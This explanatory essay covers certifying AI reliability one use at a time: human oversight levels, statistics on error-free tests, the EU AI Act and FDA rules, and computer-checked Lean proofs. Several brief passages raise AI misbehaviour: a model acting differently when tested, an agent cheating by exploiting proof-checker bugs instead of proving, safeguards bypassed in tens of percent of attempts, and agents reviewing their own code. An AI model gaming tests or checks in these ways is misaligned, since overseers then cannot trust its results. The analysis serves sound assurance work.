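# Certifying AI reliability one use at a time, and the evidence needed to relax human oversight

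## What it means to certify an AI system for one use

An organisation that takes on an AI system often starts by having a person check its work. A doctor rereads the scans the system has read, a court clerk looks up each precedent an AI research tool has cited, and a software engineer reads AI-written code before it goes into the product. If the system is usually right, they seldom find a mistake. The checking still takes time, and somebody has to decide whether it may stop, for which cases, and on what evidence.

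Software teams are making this decision now. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, withdraws two-year-old advice to review every line of AI-generated code. Under the new advice, each change still needs some review and someone accountable for releasing it, but a person need not read it line by line. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. In popular code repositories, 61% of these pull requests had no recorded review and 84% showed no trace of a human reviewer, though maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on agents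 to review the code those agents wrote, and 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Many of these teams seem to have relaxed human review without writing down what would justify it.

People disagree about whether evidence can justify trusting an AI system one defined job at a time. Some say it can, without anyone first showing that the system is trustworthy in general. Others reply that a general-purpose model, which people can put to many uses its developer did not list in advance, carries the same faults into every job, so a certificate for any single job is weaker than it looks.

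### Uses, operating domains and certificates

A use is one defined job that an AI system does for stated people, on stated inputs and under stated conditions. "Sorting screening mammograms of women aged 50 to 69, taken on two named types of machine, into those a radiologist must read and those no one needs to read" is a use, while "reading mammograms" is too loose to count. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, has a close equivalent in "intended purpose", which it ties to the context and conditions the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose. In draft guidance on AI in medical product regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration likewise treats a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular "context of use", according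 to *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025), a law firm's summary.

The operating domain is the set of written limits (places, inputs, users, conditions) within which a system is supposed to work. Aviation regulators rely heavily on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system does its job safely and reliably inside a declared operational domain, and suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

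Reliability is how dependably a system performs to an acceptable standard in its operating domain, including how it fails. A system is trustworthy when the evidence justifies relying on it to a stated degree for a stated use. Others define trustworthiness more broadly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, includes security, privacy, fairness and several other qualities, with validity and reliability as the base. The narrower definition suits the question of when people may stop checking a system, but a system can meet it and still be unfair or leak private data.

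Certification is a recorded judgement, by a regulator, a buyer or some other body, that the evidence is enough for a stated use. A hospital committee, for example, can certify a system by recording its reasons in its minutes. The record should contain the three things Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*: a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (their term for the operating domain) and documented evidence. They regard a reliability claim as meaningless if any of these is missing. They also tie the evidence to an exact configuration, so if someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, the affected parts need retesting because the old results may no longer hold. This condition is hard to meet for a buyer whose supplier updates the model every few weeks.

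How much evidence a certificate needs depends on what other safeguards keep the system's errors from causing harm. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two ways to make a system safe. Engineers can assume little about the AI component and surround it with simpler guards that they understand almost completely, or they can try to establish that the component itself deserves confidence. A doctor who rereads every scan is such a guard, and allows a clinic to use the AI with only modest knowledge of it. If the doctor stops rereading the scans, the clinic needs another guard or stronger evidence that the AI is reliable. For AI tools in aviation organisations, EASA says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely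 on it without such verification.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer. Reliability also includes when it errs, how predictably and how badly. Suppose two systems that copy prescriptions into a pharmacy's records are equally accurate, each getting one in a hundred wrong. The first fails only on handwritten notes and leaves the dose blank when it does. The second fails on any kind of note and sometimes moves a decimal point when it does. The pharmacy can make the first system safe by sending handwritten notes to a pharmacist, but it can't tell which of the second system's records might be dangerous, so it must keep checking all of them.

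Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the average success rate, which is what tests of AI agents usually report, does not show whether an agent fails on a known kind of task or at random, or whether a failure was a formatting error or a deleted file. They score consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures separately from accuracy. They also note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits.

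Declining to answer can therefore be good performance. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a person. A system that hands over a fifth of its cases and makes almost no mistakes in the rest may be a better candidate for unsupervised work than one that answers everything and is right 98% of the time. The error rate has to be reported with the share of cases handed over, because a system could avoid all errors by handing over every case.

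### Levels of human check

A human check is a person's review of an AI output, either before or after the output takes effect. The degree of checking varies. Under full review, a person looks at every output before it takes effect. Under escalation, the system or a fixed rule marks some cases as doubtful, a person decides those, and the rest go through. An audit sample is a share of outputs that people review after they take effect, once full review has ended. With alarms only, people look only after a sign of trouble, such as a complaint, a crash or a figure outside its normal range.

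Each arrangement has its own weakness. Full review depends on the reviewer's attention. Escalation misses any error the system makes without signaling doubt. An audit finds errors only after they have taken effect, and a small audit finds few. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a monthly sample of 500 will contain no errors in about six months out of ten. Alarms miss any failure that looks like ordinary output.

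Organisations mix these levels, and the law calls for this. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It requires more than ordinary full review for some biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. At the other end of the range, guidance that EASA proposed in June 2026 extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Among software projects that accept some changes unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes, which suggests people choose what to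 check by how risky it looks.

Factories have long had explicit rules for moving between levels of inspection. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes H. F. Dodge's plan for production-line goods. The inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction, and returns to examining everything as soon as a defect turns up. The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* also requires that all units have the same configuration and come from stable production before sampling begins. Full inspection resumes if either condition fails or if production halts for more than three operating days. An AI version of the rule would treat a new model or a new kind of case as a change of configuration. The factory plan depends on an inspector who can tell quickly and surely whether a unit is defective, which many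 AI uses lack.

### Counting errors

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers people accept as right, such as biopsy results or the verdicts of an expert panel. NIST quotes an international definition of accuracy that allows for this, as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". If an accepted answer is wrong, evaluators will count a correct output as an error and an output that repeats the mistake as correct.

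Take an invented test in which a system reads scans from 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a disease according to the reference standard.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| System clears the scan | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 healthy people whose scans the system flagged are false positives, and the 2 sick people whose scans it cleared are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Overall accuracy is 94.9%, but a system that cleared everybody would score 98% and detect no disease.

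Which figure matters depends on which human check would be relaxed. If doctors keep reading the flagged scans but stop reading the cleared ones, false positives take up their time and false negatives harm patients. The clinic then needs to know the sensitivity and the share of cleared patients who are sick, which is 2 in 933, or about 0.2%. That share depends on the population. If the disease were five times as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would leave about five times as many sick people among the cleared.

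### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system gets through a test with no failures. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, and the useful question is how high the rate could be, given such a result. Call the rate p. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

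(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who might be tempted to call an operation safe because it has not yet harmed anyone, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

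With 250 clean cases the limit is 1.2%, or one failure in about 83. With 3,000 it is one in 1,000, and with 300,000 it is one in 100,000. The last two test sizes also appear in IEC 61508-7, part of an international standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table in which 3,000 failure-free demands (occasions on which the system must act) support the second of four safety levels at 95% confidence, and 300,000 support the fourth and strictest. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the number of tests becomes infeasible when failures must be far rarer still, as in aircraft.

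If the test has one failure, the calculation still works, but the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630 for a test of 3,000.

The limit is the worst plausible failure rate. A clinic that plans for 1.2% of cases to go wrong because 250 went right mistakes this limit for the expected rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such deliberate caution can backfire when people use the limit in later decisions. They would rather the analyst state what was already known about the rate and combine it with the test result.

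The 3/n rule also depends on four assumptions, and AI tests can break all of them. The cases must be independent, and 250 letters generated from one template may amount to little more than one case. The cases must also represent the use, with the same mix of easy and hard inputs. The test must catch every failure. If the graders miss half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. Finally, the team must not keep retrying until it gets a run with no failures. If ten versions of a system each have a true failure rate of 1.2%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass 250 cases without a failure.

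The n has to be the number of cases in which the failure being measured could have happened. If the system in the table had caught all 20 sick patients, the n for missed disease would be 20, not 1,000, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 14%.

Daniels and Tudor object most strongly to another assumption, that the chance of failure stays the same from one case to the next. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail the next day. A program with a 16-bit counter could succeed 65,535 times and fail on the following run. They conclude that, for most software, the arithmetic creates false confidence. The engineers they argue against accept that a program that fails on some input will always fail again in exactly the same circumstances, but they treat the timing of such inputs as random. Daniels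 and Tudor allow that the chance of failure might stay constant for a simple program that stores nothing between runs. An AI system that reads one scan at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones is fairly close to such a program, provided that nobody updates it and the mix of patients stays much the same. An agent that carries notes from one task to the next is much less like one.

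## The argument for judging AI one use at a time, and the case against it

The argument for judging AI one use at a time combines points from several authors and rests partly on what a test needs to be meaningful.

1. Whether an AI output causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
2. A test can measure reliability only when the testers have defined the inputs and what counts as success.
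3. Only a defined use supplies both definitions.

Evidence that justifies relying on an AI system must concern a defined use, and people can gather it for one use without establishing how the system performs in every other use.

The premises give good reason to think that evidence about the use is necessary. Whether it is also sufficient depends on an unstated assumption that the system people rely on next month will be the one they tested, doing the same job. Several of the objections concern this assumption.

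### Why context matters

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of the first premise. It gives the example of a phishing email, which is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious web page or attachment the model has no access to. To ensure that a model never wrote one, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

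They limit the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Decisions to remove a human check mostly concern this kind of reliance, so the essay supports use-by-use certification less than its title suggests.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a better example for accidents. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Nobody can therefore judge whether the robot is safe without knowing where it will be used. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the same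 point, drawing on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety emerges from a whole system, including its people, and never from a single component.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison with electricity fits the use-by-use argument because inspectors approve particular appliances and wiring rather than electricity in general.

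### Why a test needs a defined use

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains the other two premises by comparing how developers build the two kinds of system. For a task-specific system, developers collect examples with known right answers, train on most of them and hold some back for testing. The test then has a clear target, covers a known range of inputs, and gives the same result when other evaluators repeat it. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words, so testers have no held-back answers for a particular job. They instead use benchmarks of general abilities, whose questions often look little like the work people give the model. Prompts and further training can also change how the model does a job, so results from testing the model without them may not apply. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds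 that these tests leave out who is using the system and why.

The fullest proposal for assessing each use comes from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, and proposes that developers who want to use one in several fields assess the risks of each intended use.

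The assessment begins with an operating domain, an idea Khlaaf borrows from self-driving cars and widens to five categories:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
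- assets, such as money, data and staff

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and write down each hazard, what would trigger it and what it could do. They rate its severity and likelihood, combine the two into a risk index, choose safeguards and rate the hazard again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains. One sample entry in Khlaaf's template is for a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers in non-white patients because it was trained on too few images of non-white skin. The entry lists the severity as critical and the likelihood as probable. The category for people lists nine roles for a human in the loop, including "accountability", "friction" and "warm body", so an assessor has to state what the person is there to do, which would help anyone deciding whether the person is still needed.

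Khlaaf acknowledges a large gap in the proposal. Risk depends on likelihood, and the paper leaves open how to determine likelihood, because a machine-learning model's design fixes how it learns but not what it learns. Counting errors on a defined job could supply a figure, but Khlaaf regards software failures as systematic and, like Daniels and Tudor, objects to measuring them as if they were random hardware faults. A hospital that certifies a system on 3,000 error-free cases would follow Khlaaf on the scope of the assessment but use a kind of evidence that Khlaaf distrusts.

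People who judge each use separately can still be strict. In a September 2026 podcast listed in the AI Now Institute's *Related Publications*, Khlaaf discussed why military AI systems are far less reliable than their marketing suggests, especially in combat.

### Objections and replies

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe restrictions that developers can place in the training data, in the model's learned weights, or in filters around the finished system. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data benefits every use, including uses nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make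 exceptions for sexual images of children and for memorised copyrighted text, which are harmful or unlawful whatever the user does next. Developers use several layers of safeguards at once, as the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes.

Supporters of use-by-use certification can accept all of this. Better training data may make a model safer everywhere, but a pharmacy still won't know how often the model misplaces a decimal point in the pharmacy's records. Wang and colleagues also allow rules for models, provided that rules for uses cannot handle the risk, that the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and that the benefits outweigh the harms. O'Keefe's reply therefore refutes the claim in the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but not the premises about testing.

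A more damaging criticism is that even when a use is defined, nobody may be able to say what counts as success. Relins and Birks (2026) make this criticism in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which discusses police forces that want general-purpose models to draft reports and summarise intelligence. A summary can mislead even if every fact in it is right, because the model left something out or gave it the wrong weight. Success looks easy to check for computer code, but they cite a 2025 finding that programs that passed automatic tests were often still unfit for use. They do not think human review solves the problem, because to find an error in a long analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out again, which takes the time the system was meant to save.

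The best answer is that such a job should not get a certificate, since judging AI one use at a time does not require every use to pass. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are evaluation methods and findings for specific policing tasks, a standard they call concrete and achievable. They are asking for evidence gathered one use at a time, and they seem to disagree with Khlaaf less about the kind of evidence people need than about whether anyone has it yet.

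Another objection is that thousands of uses may depend on one model. Relins and Birks write that its faults "travel with the model into every system built upon it", so they would treat a product built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow it looks. Engineers call it a common mode failure when several components fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues expect even different models to share limitations if they were trained on the same data.

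Shared faults matter most when one AI system checks another. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases and an AI reviewer catches 95% of errors in a general test. If the reviewer catches the same share of this system's errors, one case in 2,000 will contain an error that it missed. If both run on the same model and the reviewer misses half of the errors, the figure rises to one in 200.

Testers can deal with this by testing the two systems together on the actual job, so that the count includes errors from their shared blind spots. Shared faults across different organisations are harder to handle. They can make many pharmacies fail on the same morning, even if the average error rate in each one doesn't rise. No pharmacy's certificate will show this, so someone has to monitor across uses. A model that behaved differently when tested would be worse, because it could make the test results misleading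 for every use.

Another objection is that general-purpose models have too many uses for any authority to certify them all. Task-specific systems took specialist staff, labelled data and money to build, so few went into operation and regulators had some chance of keeping up. Relins and Birks point out that a new application of a general-purpose model requires only writing a prompt.

An organisation needs to certify only the uses where it wants to reduce human checking, and people can keep checking the rest. Certifying a component once for all its uses may not save work. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to single wheels or to an axle, in several arrangements. They found it more complex to allow for all the possibilities than to analyse one actual design. But an organisation may not recognise which uses matter. Relins and Birks imagine an AI summary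 of an incident report that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection.

The supervisor in that example has also taken the system outside its original use. General-purpose models make this easy, because they will attempt almost any task someone describes. Engineers can narrow a product by accepting only certain inputs or by replacing the free-text box with a few fixed options. They can also prepare for use outside those limits. The safety argument that McDermid and colleagues sketch has a separate part showing that the system remains safe enough outside its operating domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from data and measuring how similar two domains are, which might help an operator notice that live inputs no longer resemble the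 tested ones. None of these measures would reveal what the supervisor does with the summary, so somebody also has to ask the people who read the outputs.

Finally, suppliers may replace models faster than evidence about them builds up. In older engineering fields, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the justification for a system's safety largely settles once engineers have validated the design. With AI, the supplier may change the model without giving the system's owner a say. A clinic that grades 200 cases a day, for example, can grade 11,200 per version if its supplier replaces the model every eight weeks. Even with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate will be about one in 3,700 when the count starts again. To support a limit of one in 100,000, the clinic would have to keep the same version for more than four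 years.

A buyer can reduce the problem by contracting for a fixed version, or by running a stored set of test cases on each new version. The buyer may also learn something about a new version from the old one's results, though how much is a matter of judgement. Repeating a test costs little if a computer can grade the answers, but much more if experts must read them. The objection is therefore weak for jobs where grading is cheap and dependable, but strong for most others.

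### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They use "downstream" safety to mean the assessment of a system in its setting, and "upstream" safety to mean the assessment of a general model's abilities before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that gives the wrong dose. They trace it back to possible faults, such as a sticking valve, and add backups so that no single fault can cause harm. Upstream testers ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. They run evaluations, have experts attack the model, and change it based on what they find.

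The standards in the two fields look far apart. Downstream targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, but when the three authors compared the fields, testers were getting past the safeguards of general models in tens of percent of attempts. They add that nobody can say whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used, and upstream tests mostly lack that context.

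They suggest that upstream testers could pass on a list of the ways a model tends to go wrong, and that downstream engineers could turn each item into questions about the job. One known weakness is that models may perform badly when inputs differ from their training data. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Engineers already work this way with HAZOP, which uses prompts such as "omission" and "too much" to find possible failures. For an AI system that summarises patient notes, "omission" might lead them to test for missing allergies. The authors call their extension of the method to general-purpose models speculative and say it needs research and automated tools, because engineers cannot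 keep up with AI development by hand.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), they and a wider group at the University of York later set out how the evidence could fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific setting. Theirs has linked parts on ethics, the whole system, any model built for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model. They concede that critics have found little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works.

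On this view, a certificate for one use would draw on information about the model, including its version, known weaknesses and the other systems that depend on it. This would partly answer the objections about shared faults and rapid replacement, but only if developers disclose what buyers need to know. Relins and Birks doubt that they will, at least for the inner workings of commercial models.

### What the law already does

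US law judges medical devices by their intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer taking the most common route to market must show that its product has the same intended use as a device already lawfully on sale and is as safe and effective. A major change in intended use requires a new submission. Since the end of 2022, the Act has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for later changes in advance, which partly addresses the problem of models that change after testing.

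The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It originally covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The Act classes a system as high-risk largely by its purpose, and lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. The high-risk class also includes certain AI in products that other safety laws regulate. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight (Article 14) and an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions (Article 15). Article 25 addresses drift by giving the provider's duties to any company that puts a system to a new, high-risk purpose.

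Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits, much as McDermid and colleagues would want. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, while those for general-purpose models already apply.

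| Duties under the EU AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026; August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other safety laws, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

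The rules that lawmakers added late therefore took effect first. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reports how OpenAI matched its practices to the EU's code for general-purpose models shortly before enforcement began. Meanwhile, a company that stops checking an AI system's hiring recommendations today breaches neither Article 14 nor Article 15, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply. LawAI also points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which makes it unclear what the makers of models must report.

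British members of parliament have focused on the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats the most advanced AI as different from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. The gaps it lists include a lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, require safety evidence before release and stop a dangerous system.

### What each side should expect from real cases

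If supporters of use-by-use certification are right, reliability will depend more on the job than on the model. The same model should qualify for less human checking in a job with narrow inputs and clear answers, but not in other jobs. When a certified system goes wrong, investigators should usually find that someone defined the use badly, for example by leaving a group of patients or a type of road out of the test.

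The sceptics should expect certificates to fail for reasons that no test of a single use could reveal, such as an unannounced update or a fault that affects many customers at once. They should expect most successes to come from purpose-built systems, or from jobs in which a computer can verify each answer. Where general-purpose models do open-ended work, they should expect people either to keep checking it or to stop checking without good evidence. McDermid and colleagues' position implies that certificates will last longest where the buyer knows which version of the model it has and how that version tends to fail.

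Good performance by a purpose-built image reader would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. The sceptics would have more trouble explaining the result if a general-purpose model did open-ended work and its measured error rate stayed the same after the human check ended and the supplier replaced the model.

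## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

For some jobs, a computer can check every answer that an AI system gives. An organisation that trusts the check can, without certifying the system, accept any answer that passes. Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a proof is supposed to establish its theorem by logic alone, and a program can check each step.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writing one used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Nobody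 is going to read a proof that long, so confidence in it has to come from the program that checks it.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal statements and proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, and new proofs can use any of them.

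To prove a theorem in Lean, an author supplies a formal statement and a proof term, which is an expression that serves as the proof. A common first example, which also appears in the online encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, is the rule that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, then gives the rule, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The second line is the proof term.

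In Lean, every statement is a type, which is roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p followed by a proof of q. A proof of the whole rule is a function that takes any such pair and returns a proof of "q and p". The function on the second line names the two parts a and b and returns them in the opposite order.

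The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then compares types. Since a is a proof of p and b is a proof of q, the pair ⟨b, a⟩ is a proof of "q and p". The statement requires this, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had written ⟨a, b⟩ at the end, the function would return a proof of "p and q", the types would not match, and the kernel would reject the proof. The comparison does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

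People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They write commands that search for the steps, or ask an AI system to do it, and Lean converts the result into a term for the kernel. A bug in the search can therefore waste time but can't make a false theorem pass. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms as a natural fit for AI.

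An incomplete proof can look finished in Lean, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add new axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. A command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on exposes both. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a stricter tool for them called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the AI's code in a sandbox, where it cannot interfere with the rest of the computer, and checks that the code proves that same statement.

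### Trusting the checker instead of the system

Checking every proof by computer avoids several of the objections to certifying AI one use at a time. When a supplier replaces its model, a clinic has to restart its count of error-free cases. Mathematicians don't need such a count, because the kernel checks each proof regardless of which model wrote it. For the same reason, a model that behaved well only during tests would have no advantage.

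A system can be useful even if it fails most of the time, as long as a computer can check its proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. If each success comes with a formal proof, the failures waste only computing time. An AI that read medical scans with the same success rate would be useless, because a clinic could not tell which 9% of its answers to believe.

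The kernel, however, now has to be correct, because a fault in it could affect every theorem checked with it. This is another instance of the problem of shared faults. In 2026 AI agents became very good at finding kernel faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August of that year on soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a proof of something false.

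Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can check a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a mistake. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of the four, con-leche, under heavy supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche's checking method is consistent if standard set theory is, and the official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler, which translates con-leche into a form a computer can run, could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language.

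In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but the extra kernels are a precaution in case an agent finds it easier to cheat than to prove the theorem.

### Whether the statement is the right one

No matter how many kernels accept a proof, this shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

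Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

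No one could prove this version, so the kernel would reject any supposed proof of it. But the kernel would accept a proof that it is false. If a mathematician asked an AI system to prove or disprove the statement, the system could return a correct one-line disproof, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong.

Definitions can cause the same trouble even when the theorem looks normal. If an author defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, but forgets to require that it be greater than 1, Lean will accept a proof that 1 is prime. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates such problems with seven tiny files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms or rechecking the proof exposes some of the tricks, but three files with altered definitions or types pass every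 automatic check, including a check by a separately written kernel, so only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the problem.

A successful proof is better evidence that a formal statement doesn't claim too much than that it claims enough. A statement that claims too much is usually false and so has no proof, while one that claims too little may be true and easy to prove. An example is the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. According to a Xena post, the meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement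 is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The theorem would be false if a bad definition had left a real group off the list, but the system might still have proved it if a bad definition had made the list too generous.

The work left to people therefore varies widely. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a Lean expert can read the statement in a minute, because human experts have already checked the definitions in Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 further lines because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

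### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model on those 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI included formal proofs for many of the manuscripts and promised to add more as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, according to Xena, but these three did not. Because no kernel had checked them, the withdrawals are not evidence against Lean. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the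 unformalized results could have issues," according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release.

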